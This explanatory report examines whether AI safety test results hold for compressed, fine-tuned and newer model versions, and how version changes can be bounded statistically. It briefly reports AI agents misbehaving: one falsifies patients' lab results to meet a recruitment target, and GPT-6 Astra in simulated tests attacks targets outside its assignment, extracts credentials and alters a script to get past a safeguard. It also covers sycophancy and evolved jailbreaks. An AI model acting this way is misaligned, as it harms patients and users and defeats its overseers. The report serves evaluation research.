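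The simulations also predicted some rates of misbehaviour before release. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation's estimate was more accurate than one simpler method's in 8 of 11 comparisons and another's in all 4, though these are small numbers. OpenAI acknowledges that an inconsistent reply from an imitated tool can still reveal to the model that it is in a simulation.

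Past failures are another source of realistic tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built evaluations based on what went wrong. The company reports that improvement on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. Such tests cover only the kinds of failure that someone has noticed, so Anthropic's plan to keep monitoring deployed models as a separate line of evidence is a sensible complement. Monitoring doesn't depend on whether a test looks realistic, although Anthropic admits that models may also understand the monitoring better than its researchers think.

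Independent evaluators will find this hard to copy because real conversations are private. OpenAI writes that outside evaluators generally can't see the evidence that would show how a test compares with real use. Brae Labs could measure Heron 3's performance on the lab's own questions very precisely and still have no way to estimate how much it differs from performance in real use. The pharmacy chain is better placed to do this, at least for its own website, because it has access to its customers' conversations. If the customers consented, its pharmacists could mark a sample every month.

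## Do safety results survive when the model is modified or replaced by a new version?

After Brae Labs has tested Heron 3, a cloud company may start selling a smaller, cheaper copy of it, or the developer may replace it with Heron 3.1. Either way, the pharmacy chain would like to keep relying on the 97%. The earlier calculation of the chain's confidence assumed a 50% chance that a substitute shares the tested system's safety. Researchers have now measured how closely real copies and successors match the original systems, and the results depend heavily on the kind of change and the behaviour tested.

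### How a copy can stay good and become less safe

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, and it can be mild or severe. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, a four-bit weight only 16, and a three-bit weight only eight. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. All three make a model cheaper to run. Fine-tuning instead adapts the model by training it further on new examples, such as a pharmacy's letters to its customers.

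People who compress a model usually check the copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, and its score on a general benchmark. These averages can hide a change in refusals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test questions are harmful requests, and the original model refuses 19 of them while the copy refuses 7. The overall score falls by only 1.2 percentage points, which chance gains on other questions could offset.

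Refusals may also be more fragile than knowledge. On a borderline request, refusing may be only slightly more probable than answering, so a small error in the weights can make answering the more likely response.

### Quantized copies

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, compressed three small models to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits and asked each copy 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, five times each. The questions mention people from different groups and ask something the text doesn't settle, such as which of two applicants, one young and one old, was bad with computers, so the right answer is always that nobody can tell.

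The two researchers then took the questions on which the full-precision model had never given the stereotyped answer and counted those on which the compressed copy gave it at least once.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Perplexity rise at 4-bit | Perplexity rise at 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
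| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

At 3 bits, between 6% and 21% of the previously unbiased questions became biased. Sampling luck is an unlikely explanation, although a question that drew no stereotyped answers in five tries might draw one in the next five. Across all of Phi's previously unbiased questions, the average rate of stereotyped answers rose from zero to 19.5%, so the 21.1% of questions that changed must have drawn stereotyped answers about nine times in ten.

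This count is one-sided, though, because it covers only questions that originally had no stereotyped answers, and those can only get worse. On questions that the models had consistently answered with the stereotype, they gave it less often at 3 bits. Across all questions and models, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. The overall change is still substantially for the worse, but smaller than a reader would infer from the 21%.

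At 4 bits, Phi's perplexity rose by 10.5%, according to Rath and Maliakkal's table. In their summary, however, they write that perplexity rose by less than 3% in all three models, so standard checks would miss the new biases. That claim fits Mistral, whose perplexity rose by 2.8% while new biases appeared on 5.6% of questions. At 3 bits, Phi's perplexity rose by 83%, which any tester would have noticed.

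*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured refusals of harmful requests in six models of up to about 7 billion weights and in 45 compressed copies of them. Most copies used GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer. The others used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit compression methods.

| Format | Copies | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Copies with steady quality but at least 10 points less refusal |
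|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 | 2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

The last two columns use different methods to identify refusals, so they don't match exactly. In the ten copies counted in the right-hand column, refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points. The number of bits doesn't explain the drop, because the 4-bit GGUF copies hardly changed. A seller who describes a product as "Heron 3, 4-bit" has therefore left out something the chain needs to know.

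The quality scores in this study may also be unreliable. In the two worst cases, both copies of Llama 3.2 1B, refusal fell by more than 60 points while BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference answer, rose by 8. Compression is unlikely to have improved such a small model, so the score was probably measuring something other than quality. This supports Kadadekar's advice not to skip a safety test because a quality score has not dropped, but it also means that a better quality measure might have caught some of the failures. Kadadekar identified refusals both by searching for typical wording and by asking a language model to judge. A second, stronger judging model agreed with the first on 90% of a large sample and changed none of the ten verdicts.

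Kadadekar also looked for the cause inside the models. The neurons most involved in handling harmful requests had 1.39 times as much compression error as the others, which fits the idea that refusals are fragile. But this was equally true of copies that stayed safe, so it couldn't predict which copies would fail. The wording of refusals was a better predictor, because failing copies tended to lose their stock opening phrases. A screen based on that loss flagged all ten failing copies, although Kadadekar built the screen from the same 45 copies.

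### When compression leaves safety alone

Safety often survives compression. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) made or collected 17 compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and expressed each one's safety score as a percentage of the original's. Nine of the 17 kept at least 90%, and the lowest, a distilled version of Qwen, kept 72%. One heavily pruned Llama kept 96% of its safety score but only 31% of its reasoning score. With GPTQ, the two models kept 84% and 87% of their safety scores. With AWQ, which did badly in Kadadekar's tests, they kept 98% and 93%.

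The disagreement may come partly from how the safety score is calculated. It averages a model's refusal of harmful requests, its resistance to prompts designed to trick it, and its willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. A copy that refuses fewer requests of every kind would lose points on the harmful requests and gain some on the harmless ones, so the average could stay level while the behaviour Kadadekar counted got much worse.

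In all the studies, performance was a poor guide to safety. Across the 17 versions, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation between retained performance and retained safety (rank correlation −0.04). Truthfulness, by contrast, mostly rose and fell with performance. They also found that larger models generally lose less performance when compressed. But since performance didn't predict safety in the small models, this gives buyers little assurance that a large compressed model is still safe.

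Compression can also damage safety in ways unrelated to refusals. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) gave models a ten-step procedure with a conditional eleventh step, alongside a second procedure as a distraction. They asked for the steps of the first procedure and counted the steps in the answer that didn't belong. They compressed one copy of Mistral-7B by low-rank approximation, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones. This copy's perplexity was only 7% higher than the original's, but it gave about 1.7 more wrong steps per request than the original. A pruned copy with 18% higher perplexity showed no detectable increase in wrong steps.

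The Kennedys say they found this in three model families, but only Mistral clearly shows it. They accept a copy if its perplexity rises by no more than 15%. The Qwen copy that failed was over that limit, at 17%, and the Llama copy within the limit added almost no steps. They also call the extra steps "invented", though some may have come from the distracting procedure. Either mistake would be serious for a pharmacist who asks an assistant how to dispense a controlled drug.

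### Fine-tuned copies

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that even slight fine-tuning can make a well-behaved model less safe. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that fine-tune a model while quantizing it. The original Llama 2 7B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After quantization by three of these methods, each trained on harmless conversations, the 4-bit copies complied with 17% to 42%. For Gemma 7B the rate rose from 9% to between 21% and 39%. Llama 2's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, was 6.65 before quantization and stayed between 6.40 and 6.71 afterward.

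The 8-bit copies of Llama 2 did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones, with 15% to 42%. If rounding the weights were the main cause, these copies should have been much safer, as Kadadekar's 8-bit copies were. The extra training is the more likely cause, although the experiment did not isolate it.

Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning. The 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 had a compliance rate of 42.4%, compared with 29.8% for the original model under the same conditions. The original's lower rate of 0.3% was measured under easier conditions, so comparing it with the 42.4% would overstate the damage.

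Safety lost in this way can also be restored. The team reports that its repair method, which adjusts only the weights that matter most for safety, returned the quantized models to about their original level of safety.

Both models are now old, and newer safety training may hold up better. But the effect appeared with every method and both models, and its direction matches the finding of Qi and colleagues. If the pharmacy chain fine-tunes Heron 3 on its own customer letters, it should not assume that the 97% still applies, even if the letters are harmless.

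### New versions under the same test

A successor differs from a copy because its developer has usually done new training to make it better. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) checked whether newer models behave better under pressure. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent has a target that gives it an incentive to break a rule. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The agent can report the shortfall, but one running MiniMax M2.7 instead falsified ineligible patients' laboratory results.

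Each scenario has two versions, one in which the model is told to meet the target and one in which it is only given an incentive to do so, so each model has about 80 runs. The team compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same scenarios.

| Family | Versions | Older model misbehaved | Newer model misbehaved | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
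| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

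Misbehaviour fell in five model families and rose in four. Only the rises for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than sampling noise, so the other seven changes could be due to chance. Misbehaviour on this test more than tripled from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so anyone who upgraded assuming the newer model was at least as safe would have been wrong on this measure. Language models judged the runs, and no human checked their verdicts. Li and colleagues recommend the benchmark for comparing versions of a model but say it can't support a general safety certificate.

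Google's openly released Gemma models show a similar rise and fall in safety between versions. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a program that evolves attacks against a model, keeping those that work best. Of the resulting attacks, 19% produced harmful answers from Gemma 2, 34% from Gemma 3 and 12% from Gemma 4. But Mitra ran the search only three times per model, and with so few runs even a gap this consistent would turn up by chance one time in ten, so the result is only suggestive. Mitra claimed statistical significance in the paper's first version but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the code.

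A simpler test in the same study is stronger evidence that Gemma 3 is less safe than Gemma 2. Mitra also sent each model 400 plain harmful requests. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 11.3% of them and Gemma 2 to 5.2%, a gap of about three standard errors. All of these figures depend on a small model that was used to judge which answers were harmful. When a larger model rechecked 46 answers that the small one had labelled harmful, it gave 34 of them the same label.

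Mitra also found that attacks evolved against one generation rarely worked on another. Against Gemma 3, attacks from the other generations succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, while a fresh search reached 34%. A tester who only replayed old attacks would have thought Gemma 3 far safer than it was. Vulnerability by topic also changed between generations. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4, but misinformation attacks still succeeded 53% of the time against Gemma 4.

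In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared eight releases from four model families. They gave each release the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, and had people rate how harmful the answers were.

| Family | Versions | Attacks that succeeded, older | Attacks that succeeded, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5 → 4.5 | under 3% | 19–20% |
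| GPT | 4o → 5 | 4–7% | 26–27% |
| Qwen | VL Plus → Omni | 32–36% | 34–35% |
| Pixtral | 12B → Large | 63–72% | 50–60% |

(The ranges cover prompts with and without images.) Ford and colleagues report a rise of 8% for GPT, but these rates imply a rise of about 21 points. They also report a fall of 5% for Qwen, whose rates hardly moved. The panel of raters shrank from 17 people to 12 between the two rounds, and a stricter panel could raise every score. The study is therefore weak evidence about the size of any change, but it does suggest that the newer Claude and GPT models resisted these prompts less well than their predecessors. Both also refused outright less often.

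### Why families can look stable and unstable at once

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested 21 open models and concluded that refusal behaviour is more stable within a model family than across families. On a set of prompts about social groups, for example, the refusal rate for harmless prompts rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the rate of unsafe answers to toxic prompts stayed under 0.12%. The Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation. The statistical support is weak because the comparison covers few generations and neither of its two tests was significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.07 and 0.14).

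The finding is still compatible with the zigzags, because a family's own rate can change a good deal while its rank among other families stays the same. In the ODCV-Bench results, Claude Opus, GPT and GLM had the three lowest rates, in the same order, among both the older and the newer models. The four families that Ford and colleagues tested also kept their order. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that the stability comes from developers' safety training, and a developer that keeps the same priorities from one model to the next would produce this pattern.

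The results also depend on the type of test. Al Hasan and Biswas used single prompts, on which Llama's rate of unsafe answers was already close to zero and had little room to fall. Li and colleagues gave agents long tasks with a tempting shortcut, which training on single harmful prompts may not cover.

The nine ODCV-Bench pairs give a rough estimate of how well an old score predicts a new model's behavior. If a family's older model misbehaved 10 points less often than the average older model, its newer model misbehaved about 8 points less often than the average newer one. Without Claude Opus, that 8-point gap shrinks to about 6. So the old score alone still gives a buyer most of the information about how the family compares with its rivals. But a prediction made this way would have been off by 23 points for Grok.

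### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A safety result can also fail when the provider updates a model without renaming it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

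*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation for the sycophancy, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down in training. People often like answers that agree with them, so training on immediate approval can reward sycophancy.

OpenAI admitted that its pre-launch checks missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which came to light only when people used the model. The company concluded that it should test for behavioural faults as it would for any other safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). Until then, a version could evidently pass OpenAI's release process with such a fault.

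OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April and gave users an earlier version. If that was exactly the version it had used before, the old test results applied again, whereas a repaired model would have needed new ones. But an outsider would have had trouble working out which results applied. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch, so an undated safety score for "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" could belong to any of about six versions.

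### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

In September 2026 the UK's AISI published a comparison of GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was entirely simulated and used a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The attacks were on the software supply chain, meaning code that other people's programs depend on.

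Astra did better than Sol in a different simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to get past a safeguard. Astra had fewer flags overall but searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

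Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600, so the two tests measured very different things. Astra may overstep less often than Sol in most work and still do so more often in the situation AISI built. Part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could also reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to attack, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and a more capable model will complete more of those it starts. Because the filters were off, neither percentage estimates how often customers would see such an attack.

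Sometimes two versions appear to differ only because of how they were tested. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anyone who had compared the old scores with another model's would have mistaken part of that error for a difference between the models.

### Which results carry over best

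Factual knowledge survives quantization best, but knowledge scores are the least useful for judging safety. All the quantized copies that von Rad and colleagues tested kept more than 97% of the original model's score on knowledge questions, and earlier studies found much the same.

Safety results are safest to reuse for a copy of the model whose weights have only been rounded to 8 or 6 bits. At those levels, Rath and Maliakkal found new biases on at most 1.3% of questions, and refusal rates in Kadadekar's copies changed by less than 3 points. The two studies agree despite using different models and measures, but neither tested a large model. At 4 bits, the outcome depends on the rounding method, and the studies disagree even about the same method. After fine-tuning, an old refusal rate is nearly worthless until someone remeasures it.

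From one generation to the next, a model family's ranking against its rivals seems to last better than any particular percentage score. The evidence comes from a handful of families, and few of the individual changes were large enough to rule out chance. Lists of attacks that a model has resisted carry over least well to the next generation, at least in the Gemma study.

The pharmacy chain could probably accept an 8-bit copy of Heron 3 on the existing evidence, provided the seller confirms it did no further training. A 4-bit copy needs to be retested on Brae Labs' 400 questions, which should be far cheaper than designing the test was. The 97% is a good reason to shortlist Heron 3.1, but not to install it unless the developer can put a limit on how much the update changed. If Brae Labs retests Heron 3.1, it should write new questions as well as repeat the old ones, because the new model may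 have weaknesses in areas nobody had reason to test before.

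## Can evidence about one version be carried to the next without testing again from scratch?

Heron 3.1's developer knows exactly how much it changed each of the model's weights. The pharmacy chain would like to use that information to calculate the most the assistant's behaviour could have changed, so that it can still rely on some of Brae Labs' findings about Heron 3. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for small networks. For large language models, the workable methods are statistical, and they cost less than a new test only in some circumstances.

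### Safety margins

Consider a filter that gives every request a score and blocks the request if the score is above zero. One harmful request scores 0.30, so the filter blocks it with a safety margin *m* of 0.30. Now somebody proves that an update of size *d* to the filter's weights can move this score by at most *L* × *d*. (*L* is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast an output can change.) The filter is then certain to go on blocking the request as long as:

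> *L* × *d* < *m*

With *L* = 2, an update of size 0.10 moves the score by at most 0.20, so the new score is at least 0.10 and the guarantee still holds. An update of 0.20 could move the score by 0.40, which is more than the margin, so the guarantee no longer holds. The updated filter may still block the request, and its score may even have gone up, but someone has to run it to find out.

Successive updates use up the same margin. After the update of 0.10, the bound alone guarantees a remaining margin of only 0.10, which leaves room for a further update of less than 0.05. Running the new filter on the request would show the actual margin, but a guarantee for thousands of requests would need thousands of runs.

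A useful value of *L* is hard to find. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of this kind for updates that change only a network's last layer. *L* then depends mainly on the largest signal that the earlier layers can pass on, and a verification program can calculate a limit on that signal.

The effect of a change in the first layer is much harder to bound because it passes through every later layer. If each layer could double it, ten layers could magnify it 1,024 times and forty layers about a trillion times. Real networks rarely come near this worst case, but a guarantee has to allow for it. The size of an update, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, also grows with the number of weights. If a developer changes each of 8 billion weights by only 0.001, the update has a size of about 89, while the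 filter in the example could tolerate anything below 0.15.

### Finding a safe region before the update

A developer can also work out in advance which updates would preserve a property, and then stay within them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a "locally invariant domain", a connected region around the current weights in which every possible setting of the weights meets a stated requirement. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

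1. The developer chooses a requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on the task the model already does.
2. Every weight gets an interval around its current value. Together the intervals form a box.
3. For each test input, a program calculates the worst output that any weights in the box could produce. It does this by carrying upper and lower limits through the network, layer by layer. The inputs that the model would still get right in the worst case give the minimum accuracy for the whole box.
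4. An optimisation program enlarges the box as far as it can while the minimum accuracy still meets the requirement.
5. The developer trains the model on new data. Whenever training pushes a weight out of its interval, the software moves it back to the nearest end.

If a weight's interval runs from 0.42 to 0.55 and training moves the weight to 0.61, the software resets it to 0.55, a step called projection onto the region. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training method, because the developer certified the whole region beforehand.

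The test inputs are only a sample, so the certified accuracy has to be corrected for sampling error. Under one of the paper's formulas, a developer who wants 95% confidence has to subtract about 6 percentage points with 400 test inputs, or 1.2 points with 10,000.

In these experiments, an updated model counted as "safe" if it kept a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. An update that taught the model something harmful would still count as safe if the model kept that accuracy. The framework allows other measures, but no experiment in the paper tested whether a chatbot still refused dangerous requests.

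In the first experiments, small image classifiers learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time, or learned pairs of everyday objects. The method mostly performed about as well as ordinary techniques for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. The team then took five commercial and open models that turn text into lists of numbers, and trained a single layer on top of each to recognise hate speech in one dataset. They calculated a safe region for that layer, then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. The guaranteed minimum accuracy on the first dataset was often high enough to be useful, though some of the updated layers did slightly worse on the new data. The underlying language models never changed, so the guarantee covered only updates to the added layer.

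A safe region may also leave the model too little room to learn. In one test with digits, a model confined to an ordinary region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a sample of the second task to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%. A developer who knows roughly what the next update is for can therefore choose a much better region, but nobody can plan this way for an urgent repair to an unexpected fault.

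Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the safe region and 16 seconds without it, so calculating the region isn't especially slow. Network size is a bigger obstacle, because the worst-case limits get looser as networks become deeper and wider. In a deep enough network, the early layers get intervals so narrow that they are effectively frozen. The team's claim that the method can accommodate arbitrarily large models is true in principle, since the current weights alone form a region if they meet the requirement, but a region of one point doesn't allow any update.

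### Reusing an old proof

Researchers who verify neural networks usually want to prove something about infinitely many inputs, for instance that a classifier gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. A ReLU, the common type of network unit, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. When a verification program can't determine whether a unit's input will be positive or negative, it can split the problem into two cases and examine each. A network with *n* such units could require up to 2ⁿ cases, but well-chosen splits usually require far fewer.

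IVAN, the tool that Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues built, saves the tree of cases from the original network's proof. It removes splits that contributed little and starts the updated network's proof from what remains. In the paper's small example, this reduces the number of checks from nine to three. IVAN checks every remaining case on the new weights, so the result is sound even after a large update. It reuses only the plan of the original proof, and the updated network can still fail.

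The team tested IVAN on networks with 300 to 9,508 units. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for a group of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. One proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. Easy proofs sped up little or not at all, and larger changes to the weights reduced the speedup. For the image classifiers, proofs ran 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast for 16-bit copies but only 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast for 8-bit copies.

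Another approach saves part of a proof as a template. Suppose a program has already proved that any signals within certain limits at the third layer lead to the right answer. If a new problem produces third-layer signals within those limits, the program can stop there. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) applied this idea to quantized and pruned networks in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* and made an existing verifier up to 4.1 times as fast.

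That figure is a maximum. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied how well templates work when many problems about one network share them, and found that the benefit varied widely. A simplified form of their formula for the gain is:

> speed-up = 1 / (1 + overhead − share of problems matched × share of layers skipped)

In a seven-layer network with templates after the third layer and a 10% overhead for making and checking them, the program runs about 1.23 times as fast as it would without templates if half of the problems match one. If only a tenth match, it runs at 0.96 times its normal speed. A template that covers many different problems has to allow for more uncertainty, which can make it too vague to prove anything. The study of these limits used networks with seven layers of 200 units each. A new tool from the same team,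 FastCert, predicts whether templates will help and drops them if not. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the earlier template method.

All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Members of the same group concede in another paper, discussed below, that such formal methods can't scale even to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Even with faster computers, someone would still have to state the property to be proved in exact mathematical terms. That can be done for "every image within this distance of the photograph", but nobody has an equivalent formula for every way a customer might ask for too much of a painkiller, or for every answer a pharmacist would consider safe.

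A proof also covers only the inputs specified in it. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, an earlier paper on self-driving cars, addresses two reasons an old result may no longer be valid. Engineers may have fine-tuned the network, or the car may have encountered inputs outside the verified range.

### Counting disagreements

The statistical approach doesn't need to look inside the model. A tester gives the same inputs to the old and new versions and counts how often one behaves safely and the other doesn't. If the new version fails on an input, then either the old version failed on it too or the two outcomes differ. It follows that:

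> new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate at which the outcomes differ

The inequality is cautious because it also counts the inputs on which the new version improved.

Suppose Heron 3 passed a larger test with no failures in 3,000 questions. Its true failure rate is then at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the law firm's 200 memos. The tester then gives both versions another 3,000 questions and finds no difference in safety on any of them. By the same reasoning, the outcomes differ on at most about 0.1% of questions. Heron 3.1 therefore fails on at most about 0.2%.

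Confidence in the total also falls, to 90%, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in the total, the tester needs 97.5% confidence in each part, which raises the bound on the total to about 0.25%.

A fresh test would have given a tighter bound of 0.1%, at the full 95% confidence, if the tester had graded Heron 3.1's answers to 3,000 new questions and found no failures. Comparison can't match this however many questions the tester uses, because the new version's bound includes the uncertainty about the old version. Grading both versions' answers to compare them is also pointless, since the grades for Heron 3.1 alone give the tighter bound.

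Comparing two versions is worthwhile when finding differences costs much less than grading answers. Suppose a cloud company offers a lightly compressed copy of Heron 3. The chain runs 30,000 ungraded questions through both versions with the randomness turned off, and 29,900 of the answers match word for word. Identical answers to the same question are equally safe, so nobody has to read them. Pharmacists read the copy's other 100 answers and find them all safe. The copy therefore failed on no question that the original passed, which adds only 0.01% to the old bound, for a total of 0.11%. At an invented price of $2 per graded answer, the chain pays $200 for grading, plus the cost of running both models, instead of $6,000 to grade 3,000 new answers.

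This wouldn't work for a retrained successor like Heron 3.1, because it would word almost every answer differently. Another language model could pick out the pairs that differ in safety, but the chain would have to account for that model's mistakes.

The tester could also repeat the original 3,000 questions. If the tester found no differences, Heron 3.1 would have no failures on them either, which would give the 0.1% bound directly. But this assumes that the questions are still a fair sample, which they are not if the developer has seen them and adjusted Heron 3.1 until it passed.

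### When both tests cost the same

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) apply the same inequality to image classifiers in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*. The original method, randomized smoothing, runs the classifier on thousands of copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and takes the most common label. If that label wins by enough, the method guarantees, at a stated confidence, that no sufficiently small change to the picture will alter the result. To certify a modified classifier, the team takes the winning label's share under the original classifier and subtracts the rate at which the two classifiers disagree.

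Here a comparison takes no less computation than a fresh vote, because each requires one run of the modified classifier. The method saves computation because measuring a rate near zero takes far fewer samples than measuring a rate near one half. For the same precision and confidence, a true rate of 5% requires 41,500 samples and a rate of 50% requires 216,900, according to the paper. Compressed classifiers rarely disagreed with their originals, with average upper limits of 0.6% to 1.0% after 8-bit rounding or light pruning, so measuring their disagreement rates took relatively few samples.

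This advantage disappears when the original's winning share is close to 100%, because a fresh measurement then takes little work too. The team's program switches to a fresh vote when that share is above 99% for one set of images and 99.5% for the other. Pass rates in safety credentials are often in this range, where comparison could save money only on grading.

The measured time saved by reuse varied a lot. Certifying one 8-bit classifier of small images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, while certifying a larger classifier of ImageNet photographs took 22.5 hours instead of 27.8. When 20% of a network's weights had been pruned, reuse was sometimes slower than starting again, at 0.87 times the speed.

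### What the inequality assumes

Both rates have to come from the same population of inputs, the one the claim is about. Brae Labs' failure rate for blunt single questions can't be added to a disagreement rate from customers' conversations, because the sum wouldn't bound the failure rate in either setting. The inequality also concerns average use. Someone who searches for the one request in 10,000 on which the new version fails may well find it, and the Gemma experiments described earlier suggest that an attacker who starts afresh on a new version can find many weaknesses that old attacks miss.

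Random outputs make the bound looser. If a model gives an unsafe answer to any question 1% of the time, purely by chance, two runs of the same version will have different safety outcomes on about 2% of questions. The tester would add this 2% to the original 1% and conclude that an unchanged model fails up to 3% of the time, which is correct but three times the actual rate. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues avoid adding this variation by giving both classifiers exactly the same noisy pictures. With a language model, the tester can turn the randomness off, but the result then applies only to that setting, and small differences can remain. Alternatively, the tester can ask each question many times and compare how often each version fails.

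The grader has to be equally good at recognising failures in both versions. If it misses a certain kind of unsafe answer from Heron 3.1, the two versions will appear to agree when they don't.

The bounds also add up over a series of updates. If the tester compares each version only with the one before, and each comparison adds 0.1%, the bound after ten updates is 1.1%. Each of the eleven bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence that they all hold falls to 45%. Comparing the tenth version directly with the last fully tested one would bring the bound back to 0.2%, but this only works if the provider still offers the old version or somebody saved its answers.

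### Regression suites

Software developers check updates with a regression suite, a fixed set of tests they rerun after every change. For an AI system, the suite might contain questions an earlier version got wrong, requests the system must refuse and harmless requests it must answer. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend this kind of testing for general work assistants that are updated repeatedly.

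A wrong answer can come from an outdated document, the wrong stored memory or a router that chose too weak a model. A test suite should therefore send its questions through the whole system. If it tests only the model, it could miss a faulty router every time.

The results are more useful question by question than as a total, because new correct answers can offset new errors. If an update breaks ten of Heron 3's answers to Brae Labs' 400 questions and fixes ten others, the score is still 97%.

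Regression suites are good at catching the return of known faults but much weaker at catching new ones. If an update introduces a fault that affects one request in 1,000, a suite of 500 randomly chosen requests has a 39% chance of including an affected one. In practice, people choose most questions because of past problems, so the chance could be higher or close to zero. A suite with no questions about flattery, for instance, would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy on every run. Because the questions are not a random sample, nobody can use the results to calculate a failure rate for ordinary use.

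A test suite also loses value as developers train or adjust the system to pass it. Adding new cases after every incident and hiding some questions from the developers can help, but the chain would still need a separate random sample of customers' questions to estimate how often Heron 3.1 fails.

### Updating a safety case claim by claim

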